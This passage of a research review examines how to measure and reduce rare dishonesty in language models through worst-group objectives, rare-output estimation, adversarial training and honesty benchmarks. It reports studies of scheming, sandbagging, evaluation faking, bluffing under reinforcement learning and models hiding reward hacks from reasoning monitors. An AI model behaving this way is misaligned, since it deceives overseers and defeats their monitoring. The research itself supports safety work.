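For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the developer could run debates on several candidate actions before the agent carries one out, which would catch some errors in time. They add that the errors human judges miss might tend to be the less serious ones. But they are far from confident in these ideas, and they don't consider even the low-stakes case strong with current techniques. In particular, claim 1 requires showing that a model isn't holding back strategies during training, which nobody yet knows how to do.

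### What a rate of 0.1% permits

Hilton (2022), in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, proposed building language models that rarely state "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the model could feasibly have known better. This definition excludes most errors that come from simple ignorance, so negligent falsehoods are closer to lies than inaccurate statements in general are. However, a model can state a negligent falsehood without believing it is false.

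Hilton, then at OpenAI, saw this as practice for aligning more powerful systems, partly because both tasks require very low failure rates. The post sets two tentative targets for claims that the model makes without hedging. In ordinary use, 99.9% of them should not be negligent falsehoods. Because this is an average, a second target is necessary. It requires that 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system be unable to get such a falsehood out of it within ten exchanges.

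At a dishonesty rate of 0.1%, a million answers contain 1,000 dishonest ones, and all of them could fall in one group:

| Group's share of questions | Answers in the group, out of a million | Dishonesty rate if all 1,000 fall there |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% |

A model can meet the 99.9% honesty target and still answer half the questions dishonestly in a group that makes up 0.2% of traffic. A group's dishonesty rate can be as high as the average rate divided by the group's share of traffic. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.1% in that group through the average alone, a developer would have to bring the average down to 0.0002%, or two dishonest answers in a million.

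One reader of Hilton's post worried that researchers who got honest answers 98% of the time might feel that alignment was "like 98% solved" and dismiss the rest. The remaining 2% could contain almost all of the problem, because it would include the unfamiliar questions on which a model can't rely on similar examples from training. Hilton agreed that this was a possible pitfall and proposed searching for tasks on which models produce negligent falsehoods, then training on those tasks.

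The reader was not satisfied. They thought machine learning researchers would work on how to train on difficult parts of the existing data anyway, and that the harder problem was how a model behaves on questions unlike any in its data. Group DRO addresses only the first problem, because it can't give weight to a group with no examples in the training set.

### An early attempt at near-zero failure

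Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran a project proposed by Christiano to test how far adversarial training can reduce rare failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) defined an artificial catastrophe, which was continuing a story with a sentence that injures a character. Given three sentences of a story, a language model proposed a fourth, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected proposals it scored as too likely to describe an injury.

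Ziegler and colleagues started with 166,210 labeled story excerpts and then collected examples that fooled the classifier. Contractors wrote 1,492 excerpts by hand, and GPT-3 produced 12,514 paraphrases of such excerpts. Contractors made another 4,904 excerpts with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers trained a new classifier after adding each type of example.

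| Test | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in randomly drawn excerpts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training thus doubled the effort needed to break the classifier but made no measurable difference to its failure rate on random excerpts. That rate was already low because the system rejected any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This strict threshold discarded more than half of the proposed sentences, yet human raters liked the results almost as much as unfiltered ones. A story has many acceptable next sentences, so a filter can reject most of them with little loss of quality. A similar filter for honesty would probably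 reduce quality more, because many questions have only a few useful answers.

Later that year, Daniel Ziegler judged the project more harshly in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) and regretted the positive tone of the team's first announcement. The team had hoped for a system that never produced an injury as far as they could tell, but they had fallen "well short". Random samples still contained failures. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher also found a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

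The post attributes part of the failure to the training examples. The contractors were trying to write any sentence that got a low score but still counted as injurious. They mostly wrote borderline cases, such as an indirect reference to an injury the day before, so the classifier had little training on blatant ones. The team also updated the classifier too rarely, and it may have learned to recognize the style of the contractors' examples without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

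The classifier also hadn't fitted the adversarial data. At the usual threshold of 50%, it classified over 99% of held-out examples made with the tool as harmless. Networks trained with group DRO in 2019 had memorized their rare examples, but this fairly small model learned too little from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The post therefore doesn't treat the result as proof that adversarial training can't work.

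Ziegler recommends that future projects study failures that require competence. The classifier could miss an injury because it misunderstood the story, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes without being better aligned. Lying, as Ren and colleagues define it, is a better test case because a model must have a belief before it can contradict it.

### How many answers a bound requires

Ziegler and colleagues also found that low failure rates are hard to measure. In a test set of 100,033 excerpts, their best classifier missed two injuries and their worst missed three, a difference too small to tell the classifiers apart. For a classifier that missed two of 2,447 injuries, a rate of 0.08%, the true rate could be as high as 0.26% at 95% confidence.

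The same arithmetic applies to honesty. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model answers fewer than 0.1% of the questions in some group dishonestly. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of finding no dishonest answer among n random ones would be 0.999^n. That chance falls to 5% when

n = log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 labeled answers with no dishonest ones therefore establish the bound with 95% confidence. If one answer is dishonest, the developer needs about 4,740 answers in total, and if two are, about 6,300. A model passes reliably only if its true rate of dishonesty is far below the target. A model with a true rate of 0.05% would give 2,995 answers without a dishonest one only 22% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.01% would do so 74% of the time.

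If a group makes up 0.2% of traffic, a random sample of ordinary use must include about 1.5 million answers to contain 3,000 from that group. Writing questions for the group directly requires far fewer answers, but the bound then applies to the written questions, which may differ from those users ask. Testing 50 groups separately takes about 150,000 answers. To be 95% confident in all 50 bounds at once, the developer needs about 6,900 answers per group, or 345,000 altogether.

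Labeling lies also requires many answers from the model. Ren and colleagues' method needs at least four per label, so 3,000 labels would require at least 12,000 answers. Labeling errors weaken the bound further. If the procedure misses half of all lies, 3,000 results with no detected lies show only that the true rate is below 0.2%.

### Estimating rare outputs

Random sampling becomes impractical at much lower rates. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that if a behavior's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n answers almost always contains no examples of it. The sample therefore can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from 10^−20.

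Even for a single question, a model can give a harmful answer only rarely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

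Their remedy is importance sampling. They build an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, sample from that version, and correct for the difference. Each harmful answer x counts as

(probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the altered model)

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers with probability 0.0001, the altered model gives them with probability 0.1, and every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model are then harmful. Each gets a weight of 0.001, so the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. Sampling from the original model directly would take 10,000 answers on average to find one harmful answer.

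Angell and colleagues alter the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it toward unsafe answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for hallucination and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which is closer to dishonesty. However, small changes in a request's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one question is a poor guide to the rest of its group.

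The altered model also has to misbehave in the same ways as the original. If it rarely produces one type of lie that the original sometimes tells, most samples will miss that type and the estimate will usually be too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to avoid this by training the model to produce the rare event more often while limiting how far it departs from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10^−9, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

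For events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7 involving the appearance of particular tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. On the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10^−7 were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value, using 128 samples per estimate after training. A developer could use such an estimate to tell a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event. But Yang and colleagues chose events with known probabilities to check their results, and a lie is much harder to define than the appearance of a token.

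### Estimating rare inputs

A rare group poses a different problem, because the model may fail every time a certain question comes up. Wu and Hilton study this case in small language models that always choose the most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the input. They estimate how often random text leads a model to produce a particular token, for probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. To check the estimates, they run the models on about four billion random inputs.

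Importance sampling worked best in Wu and Hilton's tests. It searches for inputs that produce the rare token, so, like adversarial training, it can fail if the search finds nothing. They also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating to the rare event. This was less accurate, but it doesn't require an example of the failure.

In principle, such methods partly address the objection that we can never know that a search is complete. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. If a developer could estimate the probability of lying in a similar way, training could lower the estimate directly without first finding a lie.

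Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found on the same tests that input-search methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events, while the older activation-based method tended to overestimate. Their own method, which searches through activations step by step, was less biased, but its error varied widely from token to token. A developer who wants an upper bound on dishonesty may prefer a method that overestimates, since an estimate of zero could just mean that the search failed.

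### Forecasting from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict failures that a test was too small to contain. They start from each question's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. Even if no answer in the test shows it, some questions come closer than others. They convert the probabilities to scores,

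score = −log(−log p)

and use a result from the statistics of extreme values. Under fairly general conditions, the score of the riskiest question in n rises in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 questions each produce the behavior with a probability of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 with a probability of at least 10^−4. The line then gives about 0.2% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.7%, or about once in 60 attempts, for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. The forecast can reveal this risk even though a test with 1,000 questions would probably contain no failures.

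Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions.

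Developers of frontier models face the same problem of scale. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how common behaviors are, but this method loses resolution when a behavior is sufficiently rare. The paper applies its own estimator to 12 models, two of them frontier models, to find prompts that make them consume excessive resources. The estimated probabilities varied substantially with both the model and the distribution of prompts.

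Jones and colleagues assume that this distribution doesn't change between testing and use, and their forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in scale. Even if the distribution stays the same, a rare group can make a forecast wrong. The forecast extends a trend among the riskiest questions in the test, and questions from a group where the model lies half the time may not follow it. If the group makes up 0.2% of all questions, a random test of 100 questions has an 82% chance of including none from the group. With 1,000 questions, the chance is still 14%.

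## 2021 to 2026: what honesty training lowers and what remains

A random sample of questions can easily miss a rare group on which a model fails. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to cover one such group, questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass.

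Larger models generally gave fewer truthful answers. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The largest GPT-3 did best, giving truthful answers to 58% of the questions when its prompt encouraged truthfulness, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Lin and colleagues partly selected the questions to be hard for GPT-3, writing 437 of them by testing drafts on it and dropping those it consistently got right. Larger models did better on questions with the same form but no misconception, which suggests that the wording did not cause the lower scores.

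Their explanation is that a larger model is better at predicting its training text, and that text contains the misconception. Minimizing average loss usually fails a rare group because the group contributes little to the average. Here the loss rewards the wrong answer. Giving the same text more weight would only make the model repeat the misconception more reliably, so someone also has to supply better answers.

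TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids false statements, which is closer to accuracy than to honesty. Lin and colleagues say they can't systematically tell whether a model "knows" the true answer. A model that replied "No comment" to everything would score 100% for truthfulness. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human participant's.

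Models released soon afterwards, including OpenAI's InstructGPT, did better but remained far below the human score. *HalluLens* (2025) calls the benchmark one of the most cited tests of factuality but warns that some of its reference answers are wrong or outdated. *Truth Neurons* (2025) uses an updated version with 790 questions and two answer choices for each. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. The link between model size and accuracy has also changed. In tests by Ren and colleagues, more computing power was associated with higher accuracy.

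### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained models directly against concealment. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues count "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. This category is broader than lying because a model can hide something without making a false statement. The researchers taught OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini written principles against such behavior and trained them to reason about the principles before acting.

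The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But these rates are averages, which can hide a high rate on a single evaluation. If the 26 evaluations count equally, an average of 0.4% could mean a rate of 10.4% on one of them and zero on the rest.

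Some of the improvement may also disappear in ordinary use. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers made a model more aware of this, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal before giving it the anti-scheming training. It then took fewer covert actions, but additional searching still found misbehavior.

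### Confessions

In another OpenAI project, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to get an honest report about the model's answer rather than change the answer itself. After the model answers, they ask it for a confession listing every way the answer broke the instructions. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and its reward does not affect the answer's reward, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it.

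They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke made-up facts, broken instructions, scheming and cheating. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure combines how often the model misbehaves with how often it then fails to confess, which a developer would want to know separately. The figure would be the same for a model that misbehaved 44% of the time and confessed nine times out of ten as for one that misbehaved 4.4% of the time and never confessed.

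Confessions measure a model's honesty about its own conduct, which training improved only modestly. The method also can't help when the model doesn't recognize that it did something wrong. Confessions may still be very useful for monitoring, where the aim is to identify which answers to distrust, but the first answer the user sees is as dishonest as before.

### Rates by kind of situation

System cards, the long reports developers publish on a new model's tests, increasingly separate several kinds of honesty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the card distinguishes asserting only what the model believes, expressing the right amount of doubt, and not creating false impressions through framing or omission. The card also tests separately for invented facts and for "input hallucinations", where a model makes up something about the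 material it received.

The rates differ a good deal between tests. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% and 91.8% on two tests of input hallucination, but it corrected a user's false premise only 77.2% of the time. The largest improvement is in summaries of coding work. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that 4.6% of the model's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models differ in much more than their honesty training, so the comparison does not show why the rate fell.

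Improving a model in one area can make it worse in another. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the model considerably more honest than its predecessor, especially as an agent, but somewhat easier to hijack through instructions hidden in its input. He thinks the likely reason is that Anthropic removed some training against such attacks because that training encouraged dishonesty.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less prone to hallucination and sycophancy than Sonnet 4.6. It was also significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested, and its internal activity appeared to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this on behavior. But if a model can tell tests from real use, the most important comparison is between its behavior in the two, and no system card can report that because all its rates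 come from tests.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed breakdown for small open models, in a study of training that makes models less honest. It uses DeceptionBench, which counts an answer as deceptive when the model's written reasoning agrees with its belief but its final answer doesn't. This is close to lying as Ren and colleagues define it. The table gives deception rates for Llama 3.1 8B before and after training on correct medical advice. For Qwen2.5 7B, it gives rates after training on ordinary instructions, with and without added bad medical advice equal to 2% of the ordinary data.

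| Kind of deception | Llama, original | Llama, correct medical advice | Qwen, ordinary data | Qwen, with 2% bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 14.0% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 4.7% |
| Evaluation faking | 20.0% | 25.0% | 31.3% | 12.5% |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 42.4% | 36.4% | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| Strategic deception | 23.3% | 26.7% | 24.4% | 44.4% |
| Honesty evasion | 36.4% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 20.9% |
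| Total | 26.9% | 22.2% | 18.9% | 22.8% |

Llama's total fell by nearly five points, almost entirely because honesty evasion fell. Two other kinds of deception became slightly more common, and sandbagging still had the highest rate, at 36.4%. With Qwen, the bad advice raised the total by only four points, but strategic deception rose by 20 points while three other kinds fell. The percentages imply small samples, about 45 scenarios for strategic deception and 16 for evaluation faking, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. The rise in strategic deception, from 11 scenarios to 20, is less likely to be.

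Hu, Wang and colleagues also used MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues. Training Llama on wrong mathematics instead of correct mathematics lowered its honesty from 56.9% to 34.3% on requests to provide facts, but not on requests for disinformation. Training on insecure code lowered honesty on the disinformation requests from 71.2% to 36.8%. Even when bad medical advice amounted to only 1% of the ordinary data, Qwen's honesty score on the factual requests fell by a quarter and Llama's fell by 8%.

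### When a bluff pays better than an attempt

The models in those experiments became less honest, though nobody intended that. The same can happen in reinforcement learning if the reward function gives credit for claims it can't verify. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out when this happens.

In the main example, a model has to judge whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it also gives a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a program can check this by running the function. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because a function that passes some tests may fail others. The reward is b for answering "correct", which isn't checked, r for a counterexample that works, and zero for one that doesn't, so a model can bluff by calling a buggy function "correct" and always receive b.

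If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, an attempt earns p × r on average and a bluff earns b. Suppose p = 0.7, r = 1 and b = 0.8. In a GRPO group of eight with four bluffs and four attempts, the expected mean reward is 0.75, so a bluff is 0.05 above it and an attempt is on average 0.05 below. Training makes bluffs more common, even though the model could have found most of the bugs. By this reasoning, honesty survives if

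p × r / b > 1

and in the example the ratio is 0.875. (Bottman and Oblomkov leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold.)

They tested this with two code models and two other tasks. In a logic task, the model has to say whether a conclusion follows from given rules. The answer "it follows" earns a reward of b without a valid proof, while "it doesn't follow" earns r only with a correct list of everything that does follow. In the third task, school mathematics, "I don't know" earns the guaranteed reward, so the model fails by claiming ignorance about problems it could solve. A run survives if the model gives the honest verdict in at least 60% of the cases where the guaranteed reward is tempting, and collapses if it does so in at most 20%.

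| Task | p before training | Highest ratio where every run collapsed | Lowest ratio where every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training on checked answers | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training on checked answers | 0.77 | None | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
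| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. A few runs below 1 also avoided it, because p changes during training. The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at them, and honesty recovers if p × r exceeds b before the model stops making attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. To test the explanation, they compared the checker with a lottery that rewards attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start of training. On the easier logic task at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest and then climbed back to between 68% and 85%, while all four runs with the lottery collapsed.

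### The early dip and the ceiling

The simple comparison leaves out the functions that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and training the model to give it there also makes the model more likely to give it on buggy functions. Honesty on the buggy functions therefore improves only if

p × r / b > 1 + κ

where κ is the pull from the correct functions relative to the push on the buggy ones. (Strictly, p here gives more weight to functions on which the model still wavers between the two verdicts.) The pull is strong at first and fades as the model settles on the right answer for correct functions, since a group in which all answers agree produces no update.

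A run just above the threshold therefore becomes less honest before it becomes more honest. In the logic task, honesty fell mildly, from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to at least 94%. On code, where 1 + κ starts at about 2.1, honesty in runs at a ratio of 1.25 fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training ended. A developer who looked at such a run halfway through would probably conclude that the reward teaches bluffing and abandon it.

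Leaving correct functions out of training removes the dip but does more harm than good. In the only run without them, the Qwen model identified 92% of buggy functions after ten steps, compared with 26% when training included correct functions. By step 30, it also labeled every correct function as buggy.

Rewarding counterexamples more heavily has a similar side effect. The more strongly training pushes a model to answer "buggy" on buggy functions, the more it also pushes the model toward that answer on correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov measured the gradients before training and predicted that this spillover would outweigh the opposing push above a ratio of about 2.2. They then trained each model once below that ratio and once above it. The table gives the share of correct functions that the model called correct.

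| Model | Before training | After training at ratio 2 | After training at ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5 | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct functions buggy. They also recognized 93% and 87% of the buggy ones, so a developer who measured honesty only on buggy functions would have chosen this setting and missed the errors on correct ones.

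If a target payoff is too low for the starting model, the results suggest starting with a higher payoff and lowering it once the model's attempts have improved. On the harder logic task, at an r/b that gives the untrained model a ratio of 0.92, three runs from a model prepared this way stayed at least 67% honest throughout. Without this preparation, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and was still at most 47% after 160 steps.

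Whether a collapsed model is lying depends on what it believes. On the easier logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear classifier to the model's internal activity before training and applied it unchanged afterwards. Given one puzzle of each kind, the classifier still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time, although the model now gave the same answer to nearly every puzzle. The information was still present in the model, which fits lying better than confusion. However, a signal that a classifier can read is weaker evidence of a belief than a consistent answer to neutral questions.

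The models are small (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters), and every code run used a single random seed. The exact thresholds may not carry over to larger models. The mechanism only requires a reward that gives credit for one verdict without checking it, as many rewards for open-ended questions probably do.

### Penalizing what the model writes down

Google found a case in which training lowered the visible sign of a problem but not the problem itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

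Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures for a small run that was not part of any production model. Words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed about the same, so the penalty is the likely cause.

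The first figure is misleading on its own, as a rough calculation shows. The calculation starts with 100 hacks, 11 silent and 89 openly discussed. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to the signs of hacking, there would be 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 openly discussed. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen by about a tenth, while silent ones would have roughly quadrupled.

The measure here is whether the reasoning discloses what the model is doing. Ren and colleagues exclude omissions, so they wouldn't count a silent hack as a lie. Silent hacks still matter for honesty training, because if a developer grades honesty by reading the reasoning, a model can earn a good grade by writing less. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

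How much a model could exploit this depends on how well it controls its own reasoning text. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at controlling its reasoning text, better than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

### Guessing when the model doesn't know

Models also differ widely in how often they admit that they don't know something. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including business, law, health and software engineering. The scoring deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) drops questions that had become too easy. Both versions come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

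The firm reports a "hallucination rate", defined as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so it is in effect a group rate for the questions that the model can't answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A few weeks earlier it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

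An overall average hides much of this. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it didn't correctly answer 21% of the questions, it guessed wrongly on about 57% (12 out of 21) of those it couldn't answer.

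A low hallucination rate is not enough either. LFM3-1.7B, a model with under two billion parameters, had one of the lowest rates, 8%. A model that knows very little can achieve this by declining most questions, just as "No comment" earns full marks on TruthfulQA. The rate is also measured on a different group of questions for each model, because the group consists of the questions that model fails to answer correctly. If a model learns the answers to questions on which it used to admit ignorance, its hallucination rate rises even though it makes no more wrong guesses than before.

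The hallucination rate measures whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge. A wrong guess isn't a lie if the model believes it or has no stable belief. Presenting a guess as knowledge is closer to dishonesty, but the rate doesn't distinguish a confident wrong answer from a hesitant one.

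## What a worst-group objective for honesty would require

Lying and guessing rates differ widely from one kind of question to another. A developer could do more than report the differences, and train the model to lower whichever rate is highest. Let D_g(θ) be the share of dishonest answers that a model with parameters θ gives to questions from group g. The objective is

min over θ of [ max over g of D_g(θ) ]

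where D_g(θ) is the mean of d(x, y) over questions x from the group and answers y that the model samples. A judge, usually another language model, sets d(x, y) to 1 for a dishonest answer and 0 for an honest one. Because the judge's verdict has no gradient, training would use reinforcement learning that rewards honest answers, with group DRO's adaptive weights on the updates from each group.

No published study appears to have trained a language model on this objective. Panaganti and colleagues use the closest method, but they reward correct mathematics. *TruthRL* (2025) trains for truthfulness by rewarding correct answers, penalizing hallucinations and scoring abstentions separately. However, it maximizes the expected score over all questions, so a rare group has little influence on the objective. Most of what follows is therefore inference from related results.

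### Choosing the groups

Honesty can vary a lot even between broad categories. *HonestLLM* (2024) reports honesty rates for six categories. ChatGPT ranged from 37.8% on questions about its own identity to 73.7% on questions that call for professional skills. GPT-4 ranged from 79.3% on questions about senses and live interaction to 99.6% on questions about recent information. The two models had different worst categories, so groups based on one model's failures may not suit the next model.

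Topics are easy to label because a classifier can usually recognize them from the question. But one topic can contain very different situations. Medicine, for example, includes both plain questions about doses and requests to make a failed drug trial sound successful, and a model may lie only in response to the latter.

Language is just as easy to label, but the evidence conflicts on whether models hallucinate more in languages with less text. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found consistently higher hallucination rates in languages with less training text, particularly Icelandic. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) covers 30 languages and finds that the rate, adjusted for answer length, seems unrelated to how much text a language has online. The studies used different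 models and measures, and the choice of measure alone can change which group is worst. If every claim has a 1% chance of being false, 4.9% of answers with five claims contain an error, as do 18.2% of answers with 20 claims. An objective that counts faulty answers would then concentrate on the language with the longest answers.

If the objective targets lying rather than inaccuracy, the best way to group prompts is probably by the kind of pressure they put on the model. Ren and colleagues used pressure to elicit lies, which the models then acknowledged in self-reports. According to *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, a forum post about their benchmark, the situations include professional communication, statistical reporting and requests for disinformation. Real users' questions don't come with these labels, though, and a developer can list only the kinds of pressure they think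 of.

A developer could also group questions by whether anyone can check the answer. Bottman and Oblomkov's models learned to bluff where the reward gave credit for unverified claims, so dishonesty is plausibly most common on questions nobody can check, though it is also hardest to measure there.

| Groups based on | Main advantage | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Easy to label | Lies that depend on the situation and not the subject |
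| Language | Easy to label | Lies that are equally common in every language |
| Pressure on the model | Close to the cause of many lies | Unforeseen kinds of pressure, and lies without any |
| Whether answers can be checked | Close to the weak points of the reward | Lies about checkable facts |

Combining topic, language, pressure and checkability would miss less but create many more groups. Twenty topics, ten languages, three levels of pressure and two levels of checkability make 1,200 groups. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes at least about 3,000 labeled answers per group, so a single evaluation would need 3.6 million labels. It seems more practical to train on a few groups based on pressure and checkability, and to use topics and languages for occasional audits.

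### Rare groups and rare outputs

If a group makes up 0.1% of the questions, the objective can raise its training weight at most 1,000-fold. That would help with a failure like the one in the opening example, where model A lies on 60% of the questions in a rare group. Almost every set of eight sampled answers from that group contains both lies and honest answers, so training can favor the honest ones.

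Extra weight helps much less if the lies themselves are rare. At 99.9% honesty, a group of eight answers has a 1 − 0.999^8, or 0.8%, chance of including a dishonest one. In the other 99.2% of groups, all eight answers get the same reward, so they provide no learning signal for GRPO, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

Bottman and Oblomkov derive the expected size of the update. If the model answers a question honestly with probability h, the expected push toward honesty from n sampled answers is

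(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (mean reward for honest answers − mean reward for dishonest ones)

The table applies this to groups of eight answers.

| Honesty rate h | Chance that eight answers include both kinds | Expected update, relative to h = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1/250 |
| 40% (model A's rare group) | 98% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 99% | 1 |
| 90% | 57% | 1/2.8 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 1/25 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 1/250 |
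| 99.99% | 0.08% | 1/2,500 |

Including GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation only reduces the factor from 250 to about 176. A group in which the model almost always lies gives just as little signal, so the developer would first have to supply honest example answers for that group.

Each training step acts on the log-odds of an honest answer, so near 100% honesty it lowers the dishonesty rate by an amount proportional to the square of that rate. Going from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as many steps as going from 10% to 1%, and going from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about ten times as many again.

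How the developer applies the weight also matters. Suppose a training batch contains 1,000 questions from ordinary traffic, with eight sampled answers to each, and one question comes from a group that makes up 0.1% of traffic. If the model is honest 99.9% of the time in that group, only about one batch in 125 includes a lie from it. Multiplying the group's loss by 1,000 makes the update from that batch very large and doesn't help in the other 124. If all 1,000 questions come from the rare group instead, each batch contains about eight lies on average. Sampling a rare group more often is therefore better than multiplying its loss, as Xie and colleagues suspected for pretraining.

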